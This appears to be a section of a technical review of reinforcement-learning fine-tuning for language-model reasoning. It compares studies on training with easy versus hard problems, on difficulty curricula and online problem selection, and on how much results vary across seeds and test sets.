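Yadav and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on four subjects from MATH: algebra, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. After brief supervised training, each model made one pass through the problems using GRPO with a LoRA adapter, writing four answers per problem. One copy of each model trained on all five difficulty levels, and another trained only on levels 1 to 3, which hold about 45% of the problems, so it took about 45% as many steps.

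The table gives accuracy in percent on 2,680 test problems. The scores for levels 4 and 5 are sums over the paper's subject-by-subject results.

| Parameters | All levels: trained on 1–3 | All levels: trained on 1–5 | Level 4: trained on 1–3 | Level 4: trained on 1–5 | Level 5: trained on 1–3 | Level 5: trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5 | 18.7 | 12.9 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
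| 1.5 billion | 38.4 | 36.6 | 33.0 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| 3 billion | 46.9 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 40.2 | 23.6 | 23.2 |

The two smaller models did better without the hard problems, even on hard test problems. The differences are small. At 1.5 billion parameters, the overall gap is 49 problems out of 2,680, and the paper gives one score per setting. Its main text reports lower scores by difficulty level for this model, but the copy trained only on easy problems still leads (29.0% against 24.9% on level 4, for example).

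To check that the easy set did not win merely because it was smaller, Yadav and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a random 45% of the full set. It did worse than the model trained on everything, and they conclude that hard problems add noise that disturbs learning. But the result fits equally well with hard problems teaching nothing and doing no harm. In that case, the full set should match the easy set because it contains every easy problem, and the random subset should fall behind because it contains fewer than half of them. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model fit this explanation exactly. Only the easy set's leads of 2.8 and 1.8 points at the smaller sizes suggest that hard problems do harm.

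They also repeated the 0.5-billion-parameter comparison with full fine-tuning for two passes. The model trained on levels 1 to 3 again matched the one trained on all levels, so the LoRA adapter did not cause the earlier match.

### Training only on the hardest tenth

Pikus and colleagues asked which problems to train on when a trainer can use only a tenth of a dataset. Before training, each model made five attempts at every GSM8K problem and ten at every problem in Tracking Shuffled Objects, a task about following items through a series of swaps. They ranked the problems by pass rate and trained on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth around the median or a random tenth. Each run made 1,000 updates, and each update used eight answers to one problem. The table shows gains in percentage points over the untrained model.

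| Data | Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| | Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| | Phi-4 (14B) | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

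The hardest tenth of the problems did better in all seven comparisons. The paper's abstract gives the largest gain from that tenth as 47%, but the largest in these results is 40.3 percentage points. In a summary of the paper, Ye puts the gains at 34 to 47 points from the hardest tenth and 3 to 15 from the easiest. The 3-to-15-point range holds only for GSM8K with the two Qwen models and Phi-4.

Training on the hardest problems added 1 to 5 points on GSM8K and 4 to 15 on Shuffled Objects compared with training on a random tenth. The headline gap of 30 points is between the hardest problems and the easiest tenth, which few trainers would choose.

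Pikus and colleagues attribute the advantage to the share of updates whose group was informative. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, that share was 34.1% with the hardest problems and 3.7% with the easiest tenth. Across all runs, the share accounts for 66% of the variation in gains. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker, had informative groups in 20.9% of its updates even on the easiest problems, and the choice of problems made a difference of only 4 points for it.

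The starting scores are oddly low. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points on GSM8K, so it began at 60.6% or less, while *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.6% for the older Qwen2.5-14B before any reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B probably lost many points by not finishing its answers or not presenting them as the checker expected. Some of the "hardest" problems may have been those where it most often failed in this way, and training on them would then have corrected the habit.

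In another experiment, Pikus and colleagues split 1,000 GSM8K problems into those the model solved in less than a quarter of its attempts and the rest. For three models, training on the mostly failed problems beat training on an equal number of the others by 14 to 16 points. Qwen3-4B mostly failed 409 of the 1,000 problems, so the hardest tenth in the main experiment probably consisted of problems it failed in all five tries, though a model that solves a problem 20% of the time still fails all five tries about a third of the time.

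### Why the two results differ

The studies define hardness differently. Yadav and colleagues used MATH's human difficulty labels, and a single level contains both problems that a model often solves and problems that it never does. After training on all levels, their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 73% of level 1, 30% of level 4 and 15.5% of level 5, so much of level 4 was good training material for it. Pikus and colleagues used larger models and problems that are easier by human standards.

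Larger groups widen the gap. With four answers per problem and a pass rate of 15.5%, 49% of groups are informative; with eight answers, 74% are. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 5.6% of level 5 problems, the shares are 21% and 37%. These are upper limits, because they assume that every problem has the average pass rate, when the model never solves many of them. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of answers while training Mistral-Small-24B on MATH levels 3 to 5. After 100 steps, accuracy was about 6 points higher with 32 answers per problem than with 8, and training with 1 or 4 was unstable. In *DRIVE* (2025), a study of competitive programming, sampling more answers also sped up the learning of hard problems.

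Yadav and colleagues also kept their runs short and their updates small. Each problem came up once, so the model made four attempts at each level 5 problem. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 3 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate that Pikus and colleagues used.

The reward was meant to give hard problems more weight. A right answer earned 3 points at level 1 and 8 at level 5, a wrong answer lost 1.2 and 2.3 points respectively, and an answer that the checker could not read lost 6 at any level. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which removes almost all of the extra weight when a group has both right and wrong answers and no unreadable ones.

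The penalty for unreadable answers can still affect training when none of the answers is correct. Suppose a model writes four answers to a level 5 problem, three wrong but readable and one unreadable. The unreadable answer gets an advantage of about −1.73 and each wrong one gets about +0.58, so the update makes the wrong answers more likely. After training, 18.1% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's level 5 answers were unreadable, compared with 3 to 8% at levels 1 to 4. If the unreadable answers were spread evenly over the problems, about 55% of level 5 groups would contain at least one. Hard problems can therefore do harm for a reason unrelated to the model's size. Zeng and colleagues found that a penalty of −1 for a badly formatted answer made Llama-3.1-8B's answers longer but no more accurate, until training collapsed. The penalty eventually lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy as well.

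The limit of 768 tokens per answer probably mattered less. Level 5 answers averaged about 400 tokens for the two larger models, and several of the unreadable answers in the paper's examples repeat one line until they reach the limit, which a higher limit would not fix. Even if every unreadable level 5 answer had been right, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have solved only about a third of the level 5 problems.

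### A capacity limit, or too few right answers?

Yadav and colleagues attribute their results to a "capacity boundary", a size below which a model lacks the expressive power for complex reasoning, however it is trained. A simpler explanation is that the models rarely sampled a right answer to a hard problem and so had little to learn from. The paper describes a similar mechanism, in which hard problems give sparse rewards because the model seldom solves them.

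A model's capacity limit should be the same whatever data it is trained on. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 18.7% on level 5 after training on easy problems and 15.5% after training on everything, so unless the difference is due to chance, the model trained on everything had not reached its limit. Full fine-tuning doesn't settle whether capacity explains the result either, because it kept the same four answers per problem, rewards and token limit.

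Zeng and colleagues' results are clearer evidence against a limit at this size. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 8,000 problems from MATH levels 3 to 5, with eight answers per problem, up to 8,192 tokens per answer and a right-or-wrong reward. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 29.6% to 59.0%. Mistral-7B, which has more than four times as many parameters but solved only 4.2% of MATH500 at the start, got worse as its training data got harder, and its training collapsed on levels 3 to 5. The starting pass rate predicts these two outcomes better than the number of parameters does.

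Small models can also learn a very hard problem when they get enough attempts, but training on it can still do damage. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on one problem at a time, with one answer per update and no comparison between answers. The models took about 400 updates to master a problem they initially solved less than 5% of the time, compared with about 200 for a moderately hard one. Mastering one problem may involve little more than memorizing its solution, though. Accuracy on the MATH test set first rose and then fell below that of the untrained model. Adding GRPO's comparison between answers in a group prevented the fall in two of five Llama runs and three of five Qwen runs. Among problems with starting pass rates between 10 and 80%, difficulty made little difference to test accuracy.

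A shortage of right answers may be only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues' unlearnable problems lagged even when every group contained one right answer, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

A cleaner test would train two copies of the same small model on equal numbers of informative groups, one copy on hard problems and the other on easy ones. For level 4 and 5 problems, the trainer would keep sampling answers until each group held both right and wrong ones, then make as many updates as in a run on levels 1 to 3. Both runs would use a right-or-wrong reward and a generous token limit. If hard problems hurt only because the model rarely samples right answers to them, the copy trained on them should match or beat the other on unseen level 5 problems. If capacity is the limit, that copy should stay behind, and a third copy trained to imitate correct written solutions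 should do no better, even though imitation doesn't depend on sampling right answers. Neither Yadav and colleagues nor Pikus and colleagues ran this comparison.

### From easy training to harder tests

Yadav and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K and tested them on the 1,892 MATH problems whose answers are whole numbers or fractions. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model scored 44.6% after training on GSM8K, 39.4% after MATH levels 1 to 3, and 39.0% after all MATH levels. At 3 billion, the scores were 54.1%, 50.4% and 51.2%, in the same order. At 0.5 billion, they report that GSM8K training did worst, with scores of 16.3%, 22.1% and 20.2%. But their subject-by-subject results for that GSM8K-trained model add up to 24.6%, which would put GSM8K ahead at every size.

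At 1.5 billion parameters, the GSM8K-trained model solved 106 more problems than the model trained on all of MATH, and 100 of them were in algebra. On level 3 counting and probability, it scored 30.0%, while the MATH-trained model scored 41.7%. The GSM8K runs also made two passes over the training data instead of one, at more than three times the learning rate, with a reward that gave partial credit for numerically close answers. The better transfer may therefore come from more training and a smoother reward rather than from easier problems.

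When Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B on only easy problems (GSM8K and MATH level 1), the benefit shrank as the test got harder. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems, and the AIME score is an average over 32 answers per problem.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | DeepSeek-Math-7B before | After |
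|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.7 | 79.2 | 28.4 | 78.5 |
| MATH500 | 13.6 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 3.1 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 12.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Stronger models lost more by training on easy problems. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell as Zeng and colleagues made its training data easier.

Pikus and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and tested them on the first 2025 AIME exam, counting a question as solved if any of eight attempts was right. The model trained on the hardest tenth of GSM8K solved six of the 15 questions (40.0%), the one trained on the middle tenth solved four (26.7%), and the untrained model and the other two copies each solved five (33.3%). The researchers call the hardest subset the only one to give a meaningful gain, but the model trained on it solved just one more question than the untrained model.

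Results on agent tasks are mixed. In ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model scored 8.7 points higher on easy and hard test tasks combined when trained on the hard half than when trained on the easy half. In BabyAI, training on the easy half led to a score 1.3 points higher.

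## Does the order of difficulty matter?

The order of easy and hard problems in training usually changes a model's final accuracy by no more than one or two percentage points. The main exceptions are tasks that the model almost never solves before reinforcement learning. Choosing problems that suit the model's current ability has a clearer effect, letting it reach the same accuracy in fewer steps.

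A curriculum sets the difficulty of the problems a model sees at each point in training. The simplest kind sorts all the problems once, usually by the untrained model's pass rate, and goes through them from easy to hard, as Tan and colleagues did in their scaling experiments. A staged curriculum divides the problems into difficulty bands and moves to the next band after a set number of steps or when the model stops improving. Online selection re-estimates pass rates throughout training and picks problems that the current model sometimes solves. An adaptive generator writes new problems and makes them harder as the model improves.

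Most methods of ordering problems by difficulty also change the training data. A staged curriculum usually trains on some difficulties more than others, online selection skips many problems altogether, and a generator produces problems that no fixed set contains. Only sorting leaves the training set unchanged, so a gain from any of the other methods may come from the data instead of the order.

### Random order against easy-to-hard order

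*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of order. It uses generated problems whose difficulty can be set exactly. In the linear-depth problems, each person's quantity depends on the previous person's, and the difficulty is the number of inference steps. In the part-whole problems, the model adds up several people's quantities, and the difficulty is the number of people. The paper also uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver works out who is who.

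The team trained six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on the lower difficulty levels, then tested them on those levels and on harder ones. For example, it trained the linear-depth models on levels 1 to 5 and tested them up to level 18. The team compared random order with four schedules: one level at a time from easy to hard, the same in reverse, a range that widens upwards from the easiest level, and one that widens downwards from the hardest. Every schedule had the same number of updates.

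The table shows accuracy in percent for GRPO with random order and with the one-level-at-a-time, easy-to-hard schedule.

| Problems | Model | Training | Hardest trained level | One level beyond | Five levels beyond | Six or more beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-depth | Llama-3.2-1B | None | 39 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| | | Random order | 90 | 87 | 60 | 27 |
| | | Easy to hard | 91 | 86 | 63 | 28 |
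| Linear-depth | Qwen3-0.6B | None | 66 | 59 | 33 | 20 |
| | | Random order | 80 | 81 | 53 | 28 |
| | | Easy to hard | 85 | 81 | 56 | 30 |
| Part-whole | Llama-3.2-1B | None | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| | | Random order | 94 | 93 | 69 | 53 |
| | | Easy to hard | 94 | 88 | 69 | 52 |
| Part-whole | Llama-3.2-3B | None | 26 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| | | Random order | 95 | 94 | 90 | 87 |
| | | Easy to hard | 97 | 95 | 87 | 85 |

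The two orders differ in accuracy by at most 5 points, while training raised accuracy by up to 91. Each level has 128 test problems, so 5 points is about 6 answers. Easy-to-hard order is slightly ahead on the linear-depth problems and slightly behind on the harder part-whole problems. No schedule consistently beat random order, whether the team trained with GRPO, PPO or imitation of written solutions.

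The schedules trained on different mixtures of levels, partly because each run repeated its last phase. In the linear-depth runs, the hardest level supplied about 7% of the training problems when the range widened upwards, 20% in random order, 33% in the easy-to-hard schedule and 41% when the range widened downwards. These mixtures gave similar results, which suggests that neither the order nor the exact proportions mattered much on these tasks.

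The runs were short. If a batch held 256 problems, the linear-depth models received 192 updates and the knights-and-knaves models only 40. The team also fixed the number of steps, so they did not measure whether a curriculum reaches the same accuracy sooner. None of their schedules adjusted to the model's performance.

Random order may do well because the first useful GRPO updates already come mostly from easier problems, which the model can sometimes solve. Harder problems contribute once the model begins to solve them. This works only if the random mixture contains enough easy problems for the model to start learning.

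### When a schedule makes a large difference

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects with their method, E2H Reasoner, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, on Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and on Blocksworld, in which it plans how to rearrange stacked blocks. They divided each training set into trivial, easy, medium and hard tiers.

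On Blocksworld, the training set had to include the easiest problems, but they did not have to come first. The untrained model solved 4% of the trivial problems and none of the others. After training only on hard problems, it solved none in any tier. Adding the medium tier and then the easy tier still left the hard score at zero. After training on all four tiers in random order, the model solved 83% of the medium problems and 21% of the hard ones.

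The team then tested schedules that shift the sampling gradually from trivial to hard. Their main one, the Gaussian schedule, gives tier k (from 1 to 4) this weight at step t of a run of T steps:

weight = exp(−(x − (k − 1))² / 2σ²), where x = 3 × (t/T)^β

The position x moves from 0, the trivial tier, to 3, the hard tier, and σ sets how widely the sampling spreads over neighbouring tiers. A β below 1 moves x quickly away from the easier tiers. With β = 0.25, x reaches 1.7, between the easy and medium tiers, a tenth of the way through training. A simpler cosine schedule starts with most weight on the trivial tier and ends with most weight on the hard one. The table gives accuracy in percent on the hard tier.

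| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| Random mix of all tiers | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| One tier at a time | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |

For their main comparison, Parashar and colleagues used the best of the three Gaussian settings on each task, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. The setting that more than doubled the Countdown score scored less than half as much as the random mix on Blocksworld. The random mix beat four of the five schedules on Blocksworld, and even the best schedule's lead on that task is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives a different score, 21.1%, for the same random-mix baseline. On MATH, every schedule finished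 within 2.4 points of the random mix.

The evidence for scheduling is stronger for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH. Its score on hard problems fell from 24.1% to 22.0% after training on the random mix, but rose to 32.3% with the Gaussian schedule and 34.3% with the cosine one. On Blocksworld, however, the same model scored zero on every tier except the trivial one after training with either the cosine or the tier-by-tier schedule, while the random mix brought it to 38.9% on hard problems. Whether a schedule helps or hurts appears to depend on the task.

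The team also prove that a curriculum needs fewer samples than training directly on the hardest task, but the proof does not compare it with a random mix. In their numerical example with three stages, each easier stage needs about half as many samples as the next. If the last stage needs 1 unit, the earlier ones need 0.51 and 0.26, for a total of 1.77. The conclusion rests almost entirely on their assumption that direct training would need 1.8 units. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning, in which a curriculum reduces the number of samples from exponential to polynomial. Its experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also generally favoured a curriculum over direct GRPO.

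### Moving through difficulty bands

Li and colleagues compared several kinds of schedule by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a LoRA adapter, using three seeds for each schedule. Their online schedules use the eight answers in each GRPO group both to train the model and to decide whether the problem counts. The medium band, for example, accepts a problem only if three to five of its eight answers are right. The staged curriculum moves through five overlapping bands, from problems with five to seven right answers to problems with one to three.

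To decide when to move to the next difficulty band, they tested the model every 50 updates on 128 reserved problems from the current band. If accuracy had not improved by more than 1.07 points after 100 further updates, they went back to the best saved model and trained it on the next band. They set that threshold by evaluating one model ten times and measuring how much its score varied.

| Schedule | Test accuracy (mean of three seeds) | Saved model used |
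|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no difficulty-based selection | 64.4% | Best on the test set |
| Sorted once, easy to hard | 65.2% | Best on the test set |
| Held at medium difficulty | 64.5% | Best on the test set |
| Staged, after the moderately hard band | 65.9% | Chosen on reserved problems |
| Staged, 100 updates into the hardest band | 64.1% | Fixed point |

The staged curriculum beat standard GRPO by 1.5 points, or about 19 of the 1,319 test problems, and beat the other schedules with every seed, though gaps this small may be due to chance. The team's choice of saved models should if anything have favoured the baselines, since they reported each baseline's highest test score at any point. The staged runs had slightly fewer training problems, 6,833 instead of 7,473, because the reserved problems came out of the training set.

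Keeping training problems at medium difficulty, where the learning signal is largest, gave no better final accuracy than standard GRPO. One reason may be that eight answers per problem give only a rough estimate of difficulty. A problem that the model solves a quarter of the time is classed as medium about a third of the time, and one that it solves half the time is classed as too easy or too hard 29% of the time.

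Li and colleagues conclude that moving to moderately hard problems helps and that moving further hurts, though the second conclusion is less certain. Accuracy on the held-out hard problems fell with all three seeds after the last move, but the fixed-medium run with the third seed also lost 3.3 points of test accuracy in 150 updates, from 64.7% to 61.4%, without any change in difficulty. Some of the decline in the hardest band may therefore be the ordinary drop that follows a peak.

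The sorted curriculum did well even though its difficulty estimates went out of date. After 5,500 steps, the model solved the next 500 problems 56% of the time, up from an average of 40% before training. Among the problems the team tracked, the medium band lost most of its original members early, with 59% remaining after 100 steps, 30% after 500 and 21% at the end. By then, 65% of the problems in the band had come from outside it. The ranking from easy to hard largely held (a correlation of 0.81), which may be why a single sort remained useful.

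Individual problems also seemed to get easier and then harder again, but much of this is probably measurement noise. The gap between a problem's highest and lowest measured pass rates across 14 checkpoints averaged 0.28. Sampling 32 answers at each checkpoint would produce a gap of about 0.30 even for a problem whose true pass rate stayed at 0.5. But noise cannot explain the turnover in the medium band, because a problem with a constant pass rate of 0.5 would be measured inside that band about nine times in ten.

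### Choosing problems near a pass rate of one half

Measuring every problem's current pass rate would take more answers than the training itself. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, predict it instead. Their method, DOTS, repeats four operations every two training steps:

1. Draw 256 problems at random, let the model answer each one eight times, and record how often it fails.
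2. Convert every problem in the training set into a vector, using a small language model trained so that problems of similar difficulty get similar vectors.
3. Predict each problem's failure rate as an average over the 256 measured problems, in which the most similar ones count most, then adjust the prediction to fit the measured average and spread.
4. Sample the next batches with a probability that shrinks as the predicted failure rate moves away from one half.

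The weight of measured problem i in the average is proportional to exp(z·zᵢ/√h), where z is the vector of the problem being predicted, zᵢ is the vector of problem i, and h is the number of entries in each vector. The predictions were fairly accurate, and their correlation with the measured failure rates averaged 0.70 to 0.78. DOTS therefore produced about 25% more informative groups than random selection.

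The team trained three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four mathematics datasets. They tested six combinations of model and dataset, with three runs of 60 steps for each, and measured average accuracy on four tests, leaving out small ones such as AIME. The new method needed 13 to 57% fewer steps to match the accuracy that plain GRPO reached at step 60. It also beat a staged curriculum that moved from the easiest third of the problems to the hardest, as rated by GPT-4o-mini.

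The abstract reports savings of 23 to 62% in training time, but these include a second technique, which fills half of each batch with answers saved from earlier steps. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, generating answers took about 47% of each step, so reusing half of them should have saved about 23% of the time, but the measured saving was only 12%. Selection probably explains the difference, because the 2,048 answers to the measured problems add a quarter to the 8,192 that two ordinary steps need. By this estimate, selection alone makes a step about 12% longer. It would still halve the training time in the best case, but would save only about 3% in the weakest case, where it reduces the number of steps by 13%.

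*Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network alongside the model to predict its pass rate on each problem. The method found problems with a pass rate near one half 12 times faster on MATH, and 17 times faster on a larger dataset, than methods that sample answers to check each problem. These speedups apply to the search for suitable problems, not the whole training run.

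- *SPEED-RL* (2025) samples 4 to 8 answers to each candidate problem and completes the group only if the problem looks informative.
- *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) predicts the pass rate from a problem's past results, which requires no extra answers.
- *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) also uses past results but allows for drift in the pass rate, and its predictions were considerably more accurate than those of the previous method throughout training.

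Other groups got conflicting results on how much prompt curriculum learning helps. Mahrooghi and colleagues found that it did worse than plain GRPO for four of their five models on a very large problem set. *HeaPA* (2026) tested a version in which the model being trained estimates the difficulty. That version scored well above plain GRPO on one mathematics dataset and tied with a stronger baseline at 50.3%. The two tests used different estimators and different data, so the same target pass rate of one half can evidently give quite different results depending on how the trainer estimates it.

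### Generators that keep up with the model

A fixed dataset can run out of useful problems as the model learns to solve them. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating problems during training. Its 400 programs, called environments, each produce one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. A difficulty level controls the size of the problem, such as the length of the list.

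Each environment has its own window of difficulty levels, because the same level can be easy in one environment and impossible in another. The window starts at the easiest level. Once the model has tried a minimum number of problems at the top level of the window and solved at least 90% of them, the top moves up by one level. When the window reaches its maximum width, the bottom moves up as well. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments together, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12.

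One experiment compared an adaptive window of difficulty with fixed ranges, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on sorting and multiplication. When the fixed range covered only levels 0 and 1, the model mastered it and stopped learning. When the range went up to level 100, most problems were too hard and only a small share of groups were informative. The adaptive window kept that share highest. A fixed range of 0 to 20 was a stronger baseline because it matched the test problems exactly, but the adaptive window did as well or better.

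In a repeat of the comparison with all 256 environments and four models, a fixed difficulty range of 0 to 20 again did worse than adaptive difficulty on 50 kinds of problem that the models had not trained on. This is good evidence for adapting difficulty when the problems come from a generator, but it does not isolate the effect of order. The fixed range included every level that the adaptive runs used, but the fixed-range runs also sampled many problems far beyond the model's ability. The trainer discarded problems whose answers all received the same reward and sampled more until the batch was full, so the fixed-range runs mainly wasted generated answers rather than training updates.

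The headline result mixes the effect of adaptivity with that of variety. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. Training on the 400 environments raised its average on six tests by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while continuing on the original data added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. But the new environments also contained many kinds of problem that the model had not practised. The team found that models trained on 256 environments did better on unseen kinds of problem than models trained on 16, 4 or 1, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

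### Faster learning or a better final model

A schedule can help a model reach the same accuracy sooner, or it can raise the accuracy that the model eventually reaches. In the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, the first effect lowers C_mid, the computation needed for half of the total gain, and the second raises the ceiling A. If an experiment stops while both runs are still improving, its results cannot distinguish these effects. The DOTS runs stopped after 60 steps, or three to four passes through most of their datasets. In *Actor-Curator* (2026), a learned problem selector achieved a higher best score within 100 steps than random sampling or prompt curriculum learning. Both results are evidence of faster learning, but the differences might have disappeared in longer runs.

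The clearest case of a difference in speed alone is *GANITLLM* (Roy Dipta, Mahbub and Najjar, 2026), which trained models to solve mathematics problems in Bengali. It ranked the problems by how many of 32 attempts a 32-billion-parameter model got right, and trained from easy to hard in 32 stages. Each stage drew about 60% of its problems from its own difficulty level and 40% from all the others. With an 80/20 split, the models forgot how to solve easier problems. The table compares this schedule with shuffled data on Bengali versions of two tests, MGSM and MSVAMP.

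| Model | MGSM, shuffled | MGSM, curriculum | MSVAMP, shuffled | MSVAMP, curriculum | Best step, shuffled | Best step, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77.6% | 76.8% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 2,300 | 600 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 66.9% | 66.8% | 7,900 | 2,100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.4% | 28.4% | 52.5% | 52.4% | 7,300 | 1,300 |

The curriculum reached its best score on a separate development set 3.8 to 5.6 times sooner, but final accuracy was the same or slightly lower. Roy Dipta and colleagues attribute the speedup to the early stages, in which the model rarely fails every attempt at a problem. An early peak can also mean that the model learned nothing more from the harder stages. In that case the curriculum saves time only if training stops at the peak, which requires testing the model regularly.

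If better selection leaves the accuracy ceiling unchanged, it still helps a trainer limited to 60 steps but does little for one who trains until accuracy levels off. Step counts can also overstate the reduction in work. The first staged run of Li and colleagues reached its best model after 700 counted updates, while standard GRPO ran for 7,473. But the 700 exclude the answers to problems that the trainer then rejected and the updates that the team rolled back at the end of each stage. Each check on the reserved problems also took 1,024 answers, more than the 400 used for the 50 updates between checks.

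The comparisons above use random sampling from the full dataset as their baseline, so the schedules differ from it in both the mix of problems and their order. To test whether order contributes to these gains, a researcher could record which problems a successful schedule chose, and how often, then train a second model on the same problems, each repeated as many times, in random order. If the second model did as well, the mix of problems would explain the whole gain.

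## How much do results vary when nothing but chance has changed?

The few groups that have measured it found that repeating an RL fine-tuning run with a new seed usually changes final accuracy by about a percentage point or less. Some supervised fine-tuning runs have varied far more, with standard deviations of four to seven points. Small test sets add further uncertainty. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is larger than many of the accuracy gaps between models trained on easy-only and mixed data.

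### Four sources of variation

A score can change for four reasons even if the starting model, the training data and the recipe stay the same.

| Source | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finite test set | Which questions happen to be on the test | How far the score may lie from the model's accuracy on all questions of that kind |
| Sampled answers | Which answers the model happens to write | How much the score would move if the same model took the same test again |
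| Checkpoints | The step at which the trainer saves the model | How much the score depends on when training stopped |
| Seeds | The random choices made during training | Whether the recipe would give the same result again |

Only training runs with different seeds show whether a recipe would outperform the others again. A larger test set gives a more precise score for one trained model, but that model may have come from a lucky run.

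In *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with diagrams and tested whether adding noise to its internal state made its rollouts more useful for GRPO. On 10,038 questions from other benchmarks, the new method scored 53.0% and plain GRPO 52.0%. A question-by-question comparison gave a probability of 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a gap. They point out that this compares two particular checkpoints and doesn't cover the differences between seeds. With a second seed, the lead was 0.7 points, and the probability for that seed alone was 0.09.

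### The finite test set

If a model answers a share a of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The two are within two standard errors of each other about 95% of the time.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | Two standard errors either side |
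|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20% | 7.3 points | 5 to 35% |
| A small puzzle test | 200 | 44% | 3.5 points | 37 to 51% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 70% | 2.0 points | 66 to 74% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 65% | 1.3 points | 62 to 68% |
| A large held-out set | 5,000 | 41% | 0.7 points | 40 to 42% |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. It is largest at 50% accuracy and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. In Verma's practical guide, a ranking based on 36 questions changed when the test grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, that increase cuts the standard error from 8.3 percentage points to 2.2.

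An unusually hard set of questions lowers the scores of both models tested on it. The gap between the scores is therefore often more certain than either score alone, though how much more depends on how often the two models get the same questions right.

### Sampled answers

Averaging several answers to each test question removes only part of the error. If v is the variance of the pass rates across questions and s is the number of answers per question, then

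(standard error)² = v/n + (a(1 − a) − v)/(n × s)

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the sampling of answers. Only the second shrinks as s grows. Suppose a model averages 20% on the 30 AIME questions and half of the total variance of 0.16 comes from differences between questions, so v is 0.08. One answer per question gives a standard error of 7.3 points, 8 answers give 5.5, and 32 give 5.2, which is about the lowest that more answers can achieve.

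Testing only the model's most probable answer makes the score repeatable, but a small change in the model's weights can then turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Movement between checkpoints

A model's accuracy on a fixed test rises and falls from one checkpoint to the next as training updates it. Sun and colleagues recorded this for plain GRPO on AIME 2024, a test they left out of their main results because it is so noisy. They tested three models every ten steps, sampling eight answers to each of the 30 questions. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two rows, calculated from their figures, compare the spread across checkpoints with the most that random sampling of answers would typically produce on its own.

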